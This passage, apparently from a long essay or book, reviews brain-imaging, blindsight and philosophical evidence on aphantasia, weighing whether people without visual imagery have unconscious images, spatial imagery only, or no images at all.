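For *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* (2024), Weber, Christophel and colleagues recruited 20 people from the bottom quarter of scores on the VVIQ and 20 from the top quarter. On each trial, participants saw two striped patches in turn, each for 0.4 seconds and each followed by a flickering mask. A number then indicated which patch to remember. The screen showed only a dot for the next ten seconds, and then participants turned a new patch to match the tilt they remembered. Each participant completed 320 trials over two days.

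The decoder predicted the remembered tilt from activity in V1 and the two neighbouring areas during the delay. On the team's scale, 100% means a perfect prediction and 50% means guessing, which gives an average error of 45°. Accuracy during the delay was about 12 points above chance. A score of 62% corresponds to an average error of

(1 − 0.62) × 90° ≈ 34°

so the decoder gave only a rough idea of the tilt on a single trial, but it did so reliably.

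Decoding worked equally well in both groups. The results were about five times as likely if strong imagers had no advantage as if they had the advantage the team predicted. Decoding also worked in the five participants who scored below 32, a common cut-off for aphantasia.

Participants saw both patches, but information about the one they could forget soon disappeared, while information about the other lasted throughout the delay. This suggests that the lasting signal was not simply left over from seeing the patch. There is also some evidence that participants used this information. Those whose tilt was easier to decode gave more precise answers, with a correlation of 0.81 among strong imagers and 0.66 among weak ones. However, these correlations are across people, and someone who is more alert or lies stiller may both remember better and give a cleaner scan.

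The study provides only limited evidence about unconscious imagery. The weak imagers scored about 41 on average, so most of them had some imagery. Nobody told participants to imagine anything, and Weber and colleagues say that they studied working memory and cannot draw direct conclusions about imagery. Participants had also seen the patch seconds earlier, so it is debatable whether a trace of it counts as an image formed without a matching stimulus. Zhang and colleagues treat such tasks as a borderline case.

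It is also unclear what the visual cortex represented. Weber and colleagues trained their decoder on activity during the delay rather than during seeing, so the result doesn't show that the two share a code. They mention that participants may have remembered the tilt by shifting their attention without moving their eyes. For example, you could remember a two o'clock tilt by attending to where a clock hand at that angle would meet the edge of the dial. Other researchers have decoded the focus of people's attention from the same areas. A similar strategy could also explain Knight and colleagues' results with masked patches.

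### Sounds that reach the visual cortex

Sounds can change activity in the visual cortex even when people wear a blindfold. Cabbai and colleagues (2024) used this effect to look for both spontaneous and deliberate images in *Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery*. They played evocative sounds to blindfolded people with and without aphantasia. In one condition participants only listened, and in the other they tried to imagine what they heard.

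When people with aphantasia only listened to sounds, researchers could decode the content of the sounds from activity in V1, although these participants reported no imagery. When the same people tried to form an image, decoding fell to chance. In people with imagery, decoding worked better when they tried to form an image than when they only listened, and better the more vivid they said their imagery was.

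This is hard to explain if people with aphantasia form the same images as everyone else but don't experience them. In that case, trying to visualise a sound should have made their V1 patterns easier to decode, as it did for people with imagery. Perhaps listening produces a signal in V1 automatically, and people with aphantasia cannot produce or maintain it on purpose. Or they may respond to the instruction to visualise by doing something else, such as thinking of facts about the thing they hear, which interferes with the automatic signal. The difference between the two conditions may be small, though. Decoding would count as a success in one condition and as chance in the other even if accuracy was only slightly above the statistical threshold in the first and slightly below it in the second.

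The content that reaches V1 during listening also may not be visual. If a decoder can tell a barking dog from a passing train using V1 activity, then V1 responds differently to the two sounds, but the difference may reflect their rhythm or loudness rather than how dogs and trains look. A better test would be to train the decoder on V1 responses to pictures of dogs and trains, then apply it to responses to the sounds. On Nanay's definition, visual processing that a sound triggers would count as imagery, but the question about the windows depends on whether the processing represents how something looks.

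Montabes de la Cruz and colleagues (2024) also played sounds to 23 people with aphantasia, and found that decoding the sounds from the early visual cortex worked less well than in people without aphantasia. The two results are compatible, because decoding can be above chance and still be worse than normal. Together they suggest that some information about sounds reaches the visual cortex in aphantasia, but probably less than usual.

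Cabbai and colleagues also examined the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the parietal lobe. They could decode the sounds from its activity in people with imagery but not in people with aphantasia, whether or not participants were trying to imagine anything. They conclude that the precuneus has a key role in the experience of imagery. It may instead help put together a scene. If so, the information would be missing in people with aphantasia because they never put one together.

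### "Imageless imagery"

The most discussed experiment is reported in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers scanned 14 people with aphantasia and 18 controls (according to Matson, 2025, *Mind blindness decoded*) while they looked at coloured striped patches on the left or right, or tried to imagine them there when asked. They identified aphantasia using both the VVIQ and rivalry priming.

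Chang and colleagues could use V1 activity to decode what people were trying to imagine equally well in the aphantasia and control groups. But the signals differed in two ways. Each half of the brain normally processes the opposite side of what we see, but in people with aphantasia, the signals during attempted imagery were on the same side as the imagined patch. A decoder trained on brain activity during seeing also worked on activity during imagining in the control group, but it failed in the aphantasia group.

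The same-side signals could partly explain this failure. A decoder trained on brain activity during seeing learns that a patch on the left activates the right half of the brain, so it may err when an attempt to imagine the patch activates the left half.

Joel Pearson, one of the researchers, says in Matson's article that people with aphantasia seem to have images of a sort, which are "too weak or distorted to become conscious". "Distorted" fits the results better than "too weak", because decoding was equally accurate in people with and without aphantasia, although accuracy depends on how consistent a pattern is as well as how strong it is. Matson also reports that decoding shows an image-specific representation that "just remains unconscious", which assumes that what the decoder picked up was an image.

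Eye movements could explain why the signals appeared, unusually, on the same side of the brain as the imagined patch. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia* notes that the team did not track eye movements in the scanner. If participants glanced left while trying to imagine a patch there, anything still visible in the middle of the screen would move into the right half of their visual field and activate the left half of the brain. Nobody has shown that this happened. Eye movements would explain why the side of the patch was decodable but not, on their own, how a decoder could tell one pattern from the other.

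V1 also responded less strongly in people with aphantasia than in controls when participants saw real patches and weren't imagining anything, which suggests that the visual cortex of people with aphantasia may differ in ways not specific to imagery. PsyPost mentions that most participants were women and that the results may not extend to faces or scenes. In Live Science's *People who can't 'see with their mind's eye' have different wiring*, the neuroscientist Nadine Dijkstra cautions that the study is small.

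The 2026 conference abstract *The Role of V1 Fovea in Visual Mental Imagery* describes a similar task, in which participants imagined a green patch with vertical stripes or a red one with horizontal stripes, on the left or the right. In people with aphantasia, the part of V1 that processes the centre of gaze was less active during this task than when they weren't imagining anything, yet the researchers could still decode the imagined patch from its activity. This is not much evidence that V1 contained a picture of the patch. A real patch off to one side would mainly activate other parts of V1, so one would expect a picture of an imagined one to appear there too.

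### Can imagery use a different code from seeing?

In *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) argue that Chang and colleagues did not find unconscious imagery. Imagery normally produces patterns of brain activity like those of perception, but the patterns in the aphantasia group did not resemble those of perception. If this argument is right, the name "imageless imagery" is misleading, because the participants had neither the experience nor the kind of representation that makes something imagery.

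Blomkvist argues that the failure of cross-decoding creates a dilemma. An unconscious image of a striped patch should have the same content and format as seeing the patch, so a decoder trained on seeing should work on it. Since the decoder failed, either the content or the format must be different. If the content is different, the image can't explain how people remember or compare what they saw. If the format is different, it isn't clear why we should call it an image.

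Blomkvist reports that Chang and colleagues suggest the representation may be "warped" or "shifted". Nanay, in *Aphantasia, sense modalities and language*, defends their conclusion by treating cross-decoding as a separate issue. When they write that imagery and perception have different formats, he says, they mean different *vehicles*, the philosophers' term for the physical states that carry content. A floor plan in chalk and a floor plan in ink have different vehicles but the same format. On this view, the flatmate who sees nothing could have a picture-like representation of stripes, carried by a different pattern of nerve-cell activity from the one he has when he sees them. Nanay also explains the name "imageless imagery". It was one of the alternatives that came up when he and one of the researchers discussed how to talk about unconscious mental imagery without using a term that annoys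 referees.

Nanay is right that a failure to cross-decode doesn't show that a code is unlike a picture. A map shifted two centimetres to the left is still a map, even though a program that compares it with the original point by point may find no match. In the example with four cubes, C and D may play the same role in the person's attempted imagery as A and B play in seeing.

But this only removes an objection to unconscious imagery and gives no positive reason to believe in it. V1 activity could differ decodably between two patches because the person was attending to one side, or thinking "green, left". Researchers usually call activity in the visual cortex an image because it resembles the activity of seeing, and Chang and colleagues did not find that resemblance in the aphantasia group. Scholz and colleagues are therefore right that the results do not establish unconscious imagery, although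 the results don't rule it out.

Researchers could look for a warped picture by comparing many patterns instead of two. When people see stripes, the pattern in V1 changes more as the tilt changes more. If their attempts to imagine 20 different tilts produced patterns with the same order, this would suggest that imagining preserves the structure of seeing, even if it uses different cells. Two patterns are too few to show such an order. The test would not be conclusive, because a memory of each direction without any stripes could also produce this order.

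The decoder may also have failed because it was a poor one. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that some programs that are excellent at reconstructing what people see do badly with what they imagine. Zhang and colleagues compared published results for five decoders and found that accuracy was 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for imagined pictures than for seen ones. But a poor decoder alone does not explain Chang and colleagues' result, because cross-decoding worked in their control group. The weaker response to real patches in aphantasia may still have made it harder to train a decoder that would work on anything else.

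The experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the unconscious imagery hypothesis, which is that people with aphantasia have the same images as other people but don't experience them. If that were true, cross-decoding should have worked about equally well in both groups.

### Conflicting results and different tasks

Other results fit that simple version better. In a conference abstract, *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics*, Horikawa (2025) reports that cross-decoding does work in aphantasia when people imagine objects. He scanned people while they looked at pictures of objects, and trained decoders to predict the features that an image-recognition neural network computes for each picture. The network's layers compute features ranging from simple ones, like edges, to more complex ones. Horikawa then applied the decoders to scans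 of people imagining objects, and compared the predicted features with the average features of many kinds of object. This identified the kind of object more often than chance, with only slightly lower accuracy in the aphantasia group than in typical imagers.

Chang and colleagues decoded from V1, whereas Horikawa used a range of areas in the visual cortex, presumably including higher-level ones that respond to whole objects. If thinking of a banana activates some of the same higher-level areas as seeing one, a decoder trained on seeing could recognise the banana even if the person had only thought about it. The decoder might also get simple features roughly right, because when it detects signs of a banana it will tend to predict the curved edges that bananas usually have. This would not help with striped patches, since there is little to know about them except how they look. Horikawa's result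 therefore shows that seeing objects and trying to imagine them share a code, but it is less clear that this code is pictorial.

In another conference abstract, Hong and Yoon (2026), in *Aphantasia*, describe four participants, three of them with aphantasia, each scanned four times over two weeks. In one session, they looked at stripes. In another, they saw two tilted patches, and a cue indicated which one to remember for 11 seconds. In the imagery session, they saw double-ended arrows instead of patches and had to imagine stripes filling their field of view at the angle of one of the arrows. Hong and Yoon could decode the tilt from the scans in every participant, whether they had seen, remembered or imagined it.

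The stripes filled the field of view, so this decoder could not have relied on which side people attended to. But each arrow showed participants the angle, and they could have remembered the arrow's direction without imagining any stripes. Hong and Yoon conclude that aphantasia may involve a disrupted experience rather than a missing representation. They don't report whether a decoder trained on brain activity during seeing also worked on activity during imagining, which would have been the most useful thing to know. Because they studied only three people, their results are better evidence that such decoding is possible in aphantasia than that it is typical.

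The studies' results also conflict on what happens when people with aphantasia try to imagine something. Chang and colleagues decoded the content of these attempts from V1, whereas Cabbai and colleagues could not, perhaps because their tasks differed. Chang's participants tried to imagine a few simple patterns in fixed positions, which they also saw in the scanner. They could attend to the left or right without forming an image, and attention alone can affect activity in V1. Cabbai's participants wore a blindfold and tried to imagine whatever had made a sound, so they had no particular place to attend to and no picture to recall. If this explanation is right, people with aphantasia can direct a signal to the visual cortex, but the signal may be closer to a location or orientation than to an image.

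The source of an image's content may also matter. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between maintaining a picture the person has just seen, recalling one learned earlier, and generating one from a word or concept. Weber's participants only had to maintain a tilt, and those with weak imagery did this normally. A person might be able to maintain a visual trace but not start one. The missing priming and pupil effects fit this idea, since participants in those experiments had to start an image. Horikawa's result doesn't fit it, unless the activity he decoded mostly reflected knowledge of objects.

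These explanations are hard to test against each other because each team used its own task, decoder and way of selecting people. For example, the weak imagers in Weber and colleagues' study are a very different group from Chang and colleagues' participants, who were selected because they showed no rivalry priming. To separate the effects of the task from those of the sample, a study could scan the same people while they hold a pattern in memory, try to imagine it from a word, and try to imagine familiar objects.

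### The fusiform imagery node

The early visual cortex may also be the wrong place to look for images. Weber and colleagues mention patients who lost their sight after strokes at the back of the brain but kept vivid imagery. Damage to the left temporal lobe, however, can impair imagery. Given such findings, *Visual mental imagery in typical imagers and in aphantasia* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on higher-level areas.

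Liu and colleagues used a scanner that can show very small brain regions in individual people because its magnet is unusually strong (7 tesla). Ten participants had typical or vivid imagery, and ten had lifelong aphantasia and the lowest possible VVIQ score. On each trial, participants heard the names of two things and tried to picture them. Eight seconds later they heard a word such as "long" and chose the one it fitted better. Other trials concerned the colours of fruit and vegetables, the shapes of letters, the faces of celebrities and the positions of French cities.

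In typical imagers, a small region of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, was active whatever they were picturing. Researchers call it the *fusiform imagery node*. An earlier analysis of 27 brain-imaging studies had pointed to the same region. Picturing also activated areas in the frontal and parietal lobes, and areas that specialise in one kind of thing, such as faces.

People with aphantasia activated similar visual areas, but they had lower *functional connectivity* between the fusiform imagery node and the frontal and parietal areas, meaning that activity in these regions rose and fell together less closely. Liu and colleagues think that conscious visual experience, in seeing as well as imagining, depends on high-level visual cortex working together with the frontal and parietal areas. On that view, people with aphantasia may represent the beaver and the fox visually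 but fail to experience them because the representation doesn't become part of this wider activity.

But similar activation is weaker evidence than decoding. A region that specialises in faces might become active because someone pictures a face or because they recall that a celebrity has a round one. Eight of the ten people with aphantasia said that they tend to divide a picture into parts and label them when they look at it, and that they recall the labels when asked to visualise it. If they did this in the scanner, the lower connectivity may just reflect that they were doing a different task. It would then result from their lack of images rather than explain it.

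Scans of people at rest partly avoid this problem, because participants have no task to approach differently. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (2024) describes Milton and colleagues' finding that connectivity between prefrontal regions and the visual cortex was higher in people with extremely vivid imagery than in people with aphantasia. Because the scans were done at rest, this difference is less likely to come only from strategy. However, the study compared the two extremes, so the difference may be due to something unusual about vivid imagery rather than about aphantasia.

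A 2026 preprint, *Congenital aphantasia reveals frontotemporal and cingulate structural alterations underlying conscious access*, compared the thickness of the cortex and the fibre bundles connecting its parts in 18 people with aphantasia and 18 with imagery. The researchers found no reliable differences in the early visual cortex or the main visual pathways, but did find some in frontal and temporal regions and in the cingulum, a bundle that runs along the middle of the brain. They concluded that aphantasia affects the systems that integrate visual representations and make them conscious, not the representations themselves. But the direct connections of the fusiform imagery node did not differ reliably, so the study does not identify a physical cause for the lower functional connectivity.

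The journal published three reviews with the preprint. One reviewer considers the work exploratory because the researchers ran four separate sets of analyses on the same 36 people without correcting for the number of sets. The reviewer adds that failing to find a difference in the visual pathways doesn't show that these pathways have nothing to do with aphantasia. The differences the researchers did find went in both directions. The cortex was thinner in one frontal region and thicker in several others, and a measure of how uniformly fibres are arranged was lower in some bundles and higher in the cingulum.

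Another reviewer objected that the same frontal regions may help to generate images as well as to make them conscious. Someone with unusual connections there might therefore form images without experiencing them, or might never form them, and a structural brain scan cannot show which.

In their reply, the researchers say they will add two studies to support their interpretation. The first, of patients with brain damage, is meant to show that V1 is not necessary for imagery. In the second, people with aphantasia explored a map in their minds. They reported little or no image, but their eyes moved much as those of people with imagery do. This suggests that they were using some kind of spatial layout. But people can look towards where Marseille would be without picturing France, so the eye movements alone don't show that the layout was an image.

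## Competing explanations of aphantasia

The flatmate who says he counts five windows without seeing any may have the same kind of image as the other flatmate and describe it differently. He may have an image but overlook it, or have one he doesn't experience. He may also have no image at all, or one that represents where the windows are but not how they look. Each explanation has defenders, and each has to fit the evidence that people with aphantasia deny having images, score well on most imagery tasks, and lack side effects of visualising, such as the pupil's response to imagined light.

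### Different words for the same image

The VVIQ asks people to rate how vivid their mental images are, which nobody else can check. Phillips cites Kaufmann's 1981 argument that people with similar experiences may rate them very differently because they have no common standard for interpreting the scale. Suppose both flatmates have the same hazy image of the kitchen window. She calls it fairly vivid because she compares it with knowing a phone number, while he says he has no image because he compares it with looking at the window.

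People may also disagree about what counts as seeing. Schwarzkopf (2024) distinguishes *projectors*, whose mental images seem to lie on top of what they are looking at, from *associators*, who don't "see" their images but can still have a clear visual representation of a face. Associators may describe the image as inside or even behind their head. According to *Vividness of mental imagery reflects a broad range of internally generated visual experiences* (2026), many experiments seem to assume that everyone who can visualise sees the image in front of them; one asked people to project an imagined pattern onto a screen. An associator who takes "see" literally could get the lowest VVIQ score despite having a clear mental image.

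But how people describe their imagery shouldn't affect the size of their pupils. Many people with aphantasia also report images in other senses. Phillips, who considers himself aphantasic, has a good "mind's ear" and would rate his imagined sounds as reasonably vivid. If he just had strict standards for calling something an image, they should be strict for sounds too. By Phillips's summary, *Multisensory subtypes of aphantasia* (Dawes, Keogh and Pearson, 2024) found that about 30% of people with aphantasia lacked only visual imagery and about 24% lacked imagery in every sense. The rest had other profiles. For example, about 5% had kept imagery of bodily sensations and about 4% imagery of sounds.

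The VVIQ covers only visual imagery, so it can't distinguish people who lack only visual images from people who lack images of every kind. Phillips complains that almost no studies separate the two groups. The distinction matters for the puzzle about performance because someone with no visual images might still do a task with imagined touch or movement.

A defender of the reporting explanation could answer that the word "see" prompts people to compare imagery with eyesight, whereas they speak of a tune in their head without expecting to hear it in the room. That may well be true of some people in studies of aphantasia. But people who dream in pictures, or who used to visualise and lost the ability, can compare their waking minds with visual images of their own, and many of them still say that they can't call up a picture.

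### An experience that people overlook

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that people are poor judges of their own experience. If he is right, the flatmate may have a conscious image of his windows and wrongly believe he has none. The main evidence for this view is that vividness ratings hardly predict how well people do on imagery tasks. If people could judge their images accurately, we might expect those with vivid images to do better.

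An experiment by Dean and Morris (2003), which Phillips describes, suggests that the VVIQ's questions are part of the problem. People did mental rotation tasks with flat and solid shapes, then filled in the VVIQ and a new questionnaire about the shapes they had just seen. Their VVIQ scores were unrelated to their performance, but their answers to several of the new questions predicted it, including how easily they could imagine the rotation and how vivid their image of the rotating shape was. So people seem able to say something accurate about their imagery when asked about the image they used. The evidence is imperfect, because someone who found the task easy may infer that the shape was easy to imagine.

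It is also hard to explain why introspection should fail so selectively. Michel, Morales and colleagues, in *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight* (2025), note that people with aphantasia are otherwise cogent and that many report a deficit only in visual imagery. Phillips adds that they do not seem to misjudge what they see or feel. A defender could reply that introspection works worst on faint experiences and that these people's visual images are very faint, but this concedes that their images differ from other people's, which the theory was meant to avoid.

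It is also difficult to say what the theory claims. A person might fail to notice an experience because he never attended to it, as people can fail to notice a humming fridge. But if no amount of attention would reveal the image, it isn't clear what makes it conscious. Phillips doubts that conscious imagery can be inaccessible to introspection. If it can't be, the theory is hard to distinguish from the view that people with aphantasia have unconscious imagery.

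### Images that nobody experiences

Nanay holds that at least some people with aphantasia have unconscious imagery. He draws on the early experiment in which a woman with aphantasia judged as accurately as other people whether a dot fell inside a shape that was no longer on the screen. On his view, she used an image, as they did, but didn't experience it. This explanation is attractive because it accounts for their equal accuracy with a single process.

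Rivalry priming is a problem for the unconscious imagery explanation, since an unconscious image of red stripes should presumably still make a person more likely to see red during rivalry. Nanay replied by distinguishing voluntary from involuntary imagery. Blomkvist (2022) took him to mean that people with aphantasia have involuntary unconscious images but no voluntary ones. She objected that this contradicts his account of the dot task, because the experimenters had told the woman to imagine the shape. Phillips thinks Blomkvist misread Nanay, and that Nanay claimed only that voluntary unconscious images don't prime rivalry in people with aphantasia. The words Phillips quotes from Nanay support this reading, which removes the contradiction. But other people's voluntary images do prime rivalry, so Nanay needs to explain why unconscious ones should not, and Phillips says Nanay gives no reason.

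One possible explanation is that the unexperienced images are weaker. They would have to be strong enough to support normal accuracy in the dot task but too weak to affect which of two competing patterns a person sees. Without an independent measure of strength, this explanation only restates the results.

The philosopher Margherita Arcangeli (2023) makes a related proposal based on the difference between content and attitude. If you hope that it will rain and your neighbour fears that it will, your attitudes differ but their content is the same. Arcangeli treats mental imagery as a kind of content and sensory imagination as an attitude, and suggests that most people with aphantasia lack the attitude but can still use the content. Phillips asks what attitude they take to it instead. Arcangeli compares this attitude to entertaining a thought, but according to Phillips she doesn't say how it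 differs from imagining. Her alternative is that brain processes use the content without the person taking any attitude to it, which is very close to unconscious imagery.

In a review of the field, Bartolomeo (2026) also concludes that lifelong aphantasia seems to reflect impaired access to visual representations, not their absence. "Access" can't have its usual philosophical meaning here, because the flatmate can report and use the number of windows. He would instead lack whatever turns a visual representation into an experience of seeing.

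### Blindsight in the mind's eye

Michel and colleagues think unconscious imagery explains aphantasia clearly better than the alternatives do. They compare aphantasia to *blindsight*, in which people with damage to the primary visual cortex deny seeing things that they can often identify when they have to choose between possible answers.

*Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (Phillips, 2021) describes GY, the most studied patient with blindsight. He lost almost all the primary visual cortex in the left half of his brain after a traffic accident at the age of eight. GY said that he had lost all his vision on the right and that he used to walk into lamp-posts as a boy. When experimenters flashed a bright white spot in most of that area, he consistently said he hadn't seen it. Yet patients with blindsight have told Xs from Os and distinguished facial expressions, and in some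 conditions they are almost always right about which way something is moving.

On this comparison, the flatmate has an imagistic representation of his home and can use it without experiencing it. Michel and colleagues call this *blank access*, meaning that information is available for rational decisions without phenomenal consciousness. They don't claim that aphantasia is normal imagery with only the experience missing, and note that some people with aphantasia are slower at mental rotation. They also cite preliminary evidence that, like people with blindsight, people with aphantasia are worse at judging their own performance.

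Some proponents of unconscious imagery explain the missing priming and pupil responses by supposing that participants didn't follow the instructions to form images. People who are unaware of their own images may think such instructions are impossible to follow, and may not try unless the task rewards success or penalises failure. Phillips finds this unconvincing because the frightening stories required only reading, and the pupil experiment found signs of effort. He adds that people with aphantasia apparently did respond to instructions to imagine patterns in Chang and colleagues' experiment, with no special incentive. If participants lacked only an incentive, paying them to imagine a bright light should restore the pupil response. Phillips thinks this implausible, but it would be easy to test.

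### How caution can look like blindness

The comparison with blindsight is also less helpful to Michel and colleagues if Phillips is right that blindsight is degraded conscious vision. On his view, people don't report this vision because they set a very strict standard for saying they saw something. *Signal detection theory* shows how this could happen, because it separates how well people detect something from how willing they are to report it.

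Suppose a faint light appears on half the trials of an experiment, and a man has to say whether there was one. His visual system is slightly active even on blank trials, by an amount that varies at random. A light adds to this activity. He says "yes" only if the activity exceeds some level, called his *criterion*. Say that he answers "yes" on 31% of the trials with a light and 7% of the blank trials. If the activity follows bell curves of equal width with and without the light, his answers are enough to work out how well he detects it:

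1. Activity exceeds his criterion on 7% of blank trials, so the criterion is 1.48 standard deviations above the average for blank trials.
2. Activity exceeds it on 31% of trials with a light, so it is 0.50 standard deviations above the average for those trials.
3. The light therefore raises the average by 1.48 − 0.50 = 0.98 standard deviations. This is his *sensitivity*, written d′.

Now suppose each trial has two intervals, only one of which contains a light, and he has to say which. In this *forced choice* he doesn't need a criterion, because he can pick the interval with more activity. The difference in activity between the two intervals varies more than the activity in either one, by a factor of √2. His chance of being right is

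Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.98/1.41) ≈ Φ(0.69) ≈ 0.76

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. So he picks the right interval about 76% of the time, although he denied seeing 69% of the lights when asked about them one at a time.

GY was much more cautious than this. Azzopardi and Cowey tested him in both kinds of task in *Blindsight and visual awareness*. By Phillips's account, GY's criterion in the yes/no task was about two standard deviations stricter than an unbiased one. Someone that strict with a sensitivity of 1 would say "yes" to about 7% of lights and fewer than 1% of blanks, but would still be right about 76% of the time in a forced choice. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, note that GY's bias disappeared when the experimenters told him to guess if he wasn't sure. People who perform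 well can therefore deny an experience because they are cautious about reporting it.

Caution may not explain all of GY's results, however. With moving targets, his forced-choice performance matched what his "yes" and "no" answers predicted. With still targets, he did better in forced choice than those answers predicted, even after the √2 correction for the difference between the tasks. The review *The nature of blindsight* presents this as evidence that some of the information is unconscious and available only for forced choice. Phillips replies that GY's criterion for still targets may have shifted from trial to trial, which would make his sensitivity in the "yes" or "no" task look lower than it was. He also warns that the √2 rule doesn't always hold for people with ordinary sight.

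The calculation also can't show that the man experienced the lights he denied seeing. His sensitivity measures how well his brain distinguishes lights from blanks, and it would be the same whether or not he experienced activity below his criterion. So signal detection theory weakens an argument for unconscious vision, but it doesn't prove that the vision was conscious.

A cautious person with faint images may get the lowest VVIQ score and so be counted as having aphantasia. But if caution fully explained aphantasia, these faint images would still have to be good enough for the person to do as well as other people on imagery tasks.

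### "Just knowing" the answer

In *Congenital aphantasia is not imagery blindsight*, Bartolomeo and Arcangeli (2026) reject the comparison with blindsight for two reasons. They argue that people with blindsight usually do only slightly better than chance, whereas people with aphantasia often do as well as everyone else. They also argue that people with blindsight often feel they are guessing, whereas people with aphantasia say they "just know" the answer. For example, they know that spinach is darker than lettuce even though they can't picture either.

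People with aphantasia do perform better than people with blindsight on many tasks. *Probing the unimaginable* (Liu and Bartolomeo, 2023) reports that 44 people with aphantasia were about as accurate as 42 with typical imagery and 31 with unusually vivid imagery. However, people with blindsight aren't always close to guessing, as their near-perfect judgements of movement show. Accuracy also depends on how hard the questions are, so percentages from different tasks are a poor way to compare the two conditions.

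A more important difference is that the flatmate just knows the answer. Someone with blindsight has to be pressed for an answer and doesn't trust it, whereas the flatmate says "five" without prompting and would order blinds based on it. This makes aphantasia less like blindsight, but arguably a better example of blank access, since the information is more available for decisions. But he would have blank access to an *image* only if he could consult the image and not just the resulting fact.

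Michel and colleagues could reply that Liu and Bartolomeo's participants with aphantasia were less confident, and that the woman in the dot experiment had poor insight. But being a little unsure of a correct answer is very different from feeling that one has guessed it.

### Knowledge without an image

Perhaps people with aphantasia have no mental images and do tasks without them. *Mental imagery through the lens of aphantasia* (Scholz, 2025) reviews the evidence for voluntary and involuntary unconscious imagery and concludes, against Nanay, that people with aphantasia have neither. This explains their reports and the missing side effects of imagery without further assumptions. Their normal performance would then have to come from something else, such as words, rules or stored facts.

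Stored facts can explain much of how people with aphantasia answer questions about familiar things. Phillips points out that the colour questions in Liu and Bartolomeo's test were about foods such as bananas and courgettes, and asked which was light or dark. Someone could know the answer without picturing anything. Using stored facts may also explain why brain regions that process colour become active in such tasks, because other research has found that merely recalling something's colour can activate them.

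They are much less help with a randomly tilted patch that appears for a quarter of a second, or with MX's brain activity as he rotated letters. Defenders of the no-imagery view can reply that a sense of direction is enough for the tilt, but this is close to saying that people with aphantasia have spatial imagery. The two sides may then disagree mainly about whether a representation of directions and positions counts as imagery.

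Blomkvist thinks aphantasia is a fault in *episodic memory*, the system that stores particular past events and that people also use to imagine new ones. On her account, when you try to remember a birthday party, your intention sends out commands for the parts of the memory, and an index in the hippocampus supplies the address where each part is stored. Separate processes then retrieve the look of the cake, the smell of the candles and the layout of the room, and another combines them. If the visual process fails to start, you may remember the smell and the layout without picturing the cake.

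This explains why people can lose imagery for one of the senses and keep it for another. It also allows for dreams, because retrieval can start without an intention. The theory predicts that weak imagery and poor memory for one's own past tend to go together, and studies have often found that they do. People with aphantasia give fewer details when they describe past events or imagine future ones. When they draw a room from memory, they include fewer objects than other people do, but they draw them in the right places and at the right size.

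Michel and colleagues doubt that the memories are missing. They suggest that people who don't experience a detail are less likely to volunteer it, and that forced-choice memory tests show the information is there. The drawings give this view some support, because people with aphantasia also drew fewer objects that hadn't been in the room, which Phillips regards as a sign of caution. But he thinks the forced-choice evidence is weak. One of the three studies that Michel and colleagues cite didn't use a forced choice. In another, all the groups scored at least 98% on the word test, too high for any difference between them to show, and the third had a similar problem.

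Memory problems are also more prominent in some people with aphantasia than in others. Digard and colleagues found three subtypes of aphantasia among 3,883 of their respondents. People in one subtype reported weak imagery along with problems remembering their own past, recognising faces and finding their way. The other two subtypes were distinguished by how severe the loss of imagery was and how many senses it affected. Blomkvist can say that different retrieval processes fail in different people, but a theory that allows for so many combinations is harder to test.

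### Keeping the layout and losing the look

Blazhenkova and Pechenkova proposed in 2019 that people with aphantasia lack *visual-object imagery* but have *spatial imagery*, and Phillips has developed this explanation. Visual-object imagery is imagery of how things look, including their colour, brightness and texture. Spatial imagery is schematic imagery of location, layout and movement, and it need not be visual. For example, you can imagine that the sofa is to the left of the door without imagining how the sofa looks.

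The best evidence that imagining how things look and imagining spatial layout are separate abilities comes from people with brain damage. Levine and colleagues (1985) described one patient who had excellent spatial imagery but had trouble imagining colours, faces and animals, and another who could imagine how things look but had severely impaired spatial imagery. A patient of Farah and colleagues (1988) performed normally on mental rotation and on scanning an imagined map, but very badly on questions about colours, relative sizes and animals' tails. Morton and Morris (1995) found a patient with the opposite pattern, whose spatial imagery was impaired. If brain damage only ever impaired imagery of how things look, the reason might simply be that spatial tasks are easier, so cases of the opposite pattern are important.

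Experiments on people without brain damage also suggest that spatial imagery is distinct from imagery of how things look. Tracking a sound's position while blindfolded interferes with spatial imagery tasks, whereas visual tasks with no spatial element interfere with imagery of how things look.

The distinction explains much of the evidence about aphantasia. Rotating a shape or remembering the order in which boxes changed colour requires only spatial imagery, and imagining in colour may interfere. One study found that people with low spatial ability did worse at rotation when the shapes were inconsistently coloured. A person with no imagery of brightness would not be expected to show a pupil response to imagined light. Phillips suggests that such a person would also give the lowest ratings on the VVIQ, because its highest rating is for imagery as vivid as ordinary sight, and imagery of spatial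 layout alone is nothing like that.

Phillips thinks the main fault of the VVIQ is that it measures imagery on a single scale of vividness. Nobody would measure eyesight that way, since a person may see detail well and colours badly. Most imagery tasks don't require vividness either. A person could imagine a shape in rich colour and still mentally rotate it the wrong way.

In several studies using the Object-Spatial Imagery Questionnaire, people with aphantasia scored much lower than others on questions about object imagery but at least as high on questions about spatial imagery. Participants in a study by Reeder and colleagues (2024) said that they remembered the tilt of a pattern by noting where a bar would end on the screen, or by tracing its direction with a finger or their eyes. *Similar eye movements in aphantasia and visualizers during mental map exploration* (Takamura, Coustaty and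 colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on questionnaires and is also consistent with a preserved sense of spatial layout.

A lack of spatial imagery may be just as common as a lack of visual-object imagery. In a sample of 434 people, Palermo and colleagues (2022) classed 3.1% as lacking visual-object imagery and 3.5% as lacking spatial imagery, and only one person lacked both. If that is right, researchers using the VVIQ have overlooked about half the people who lack one of these kinds of imagery.

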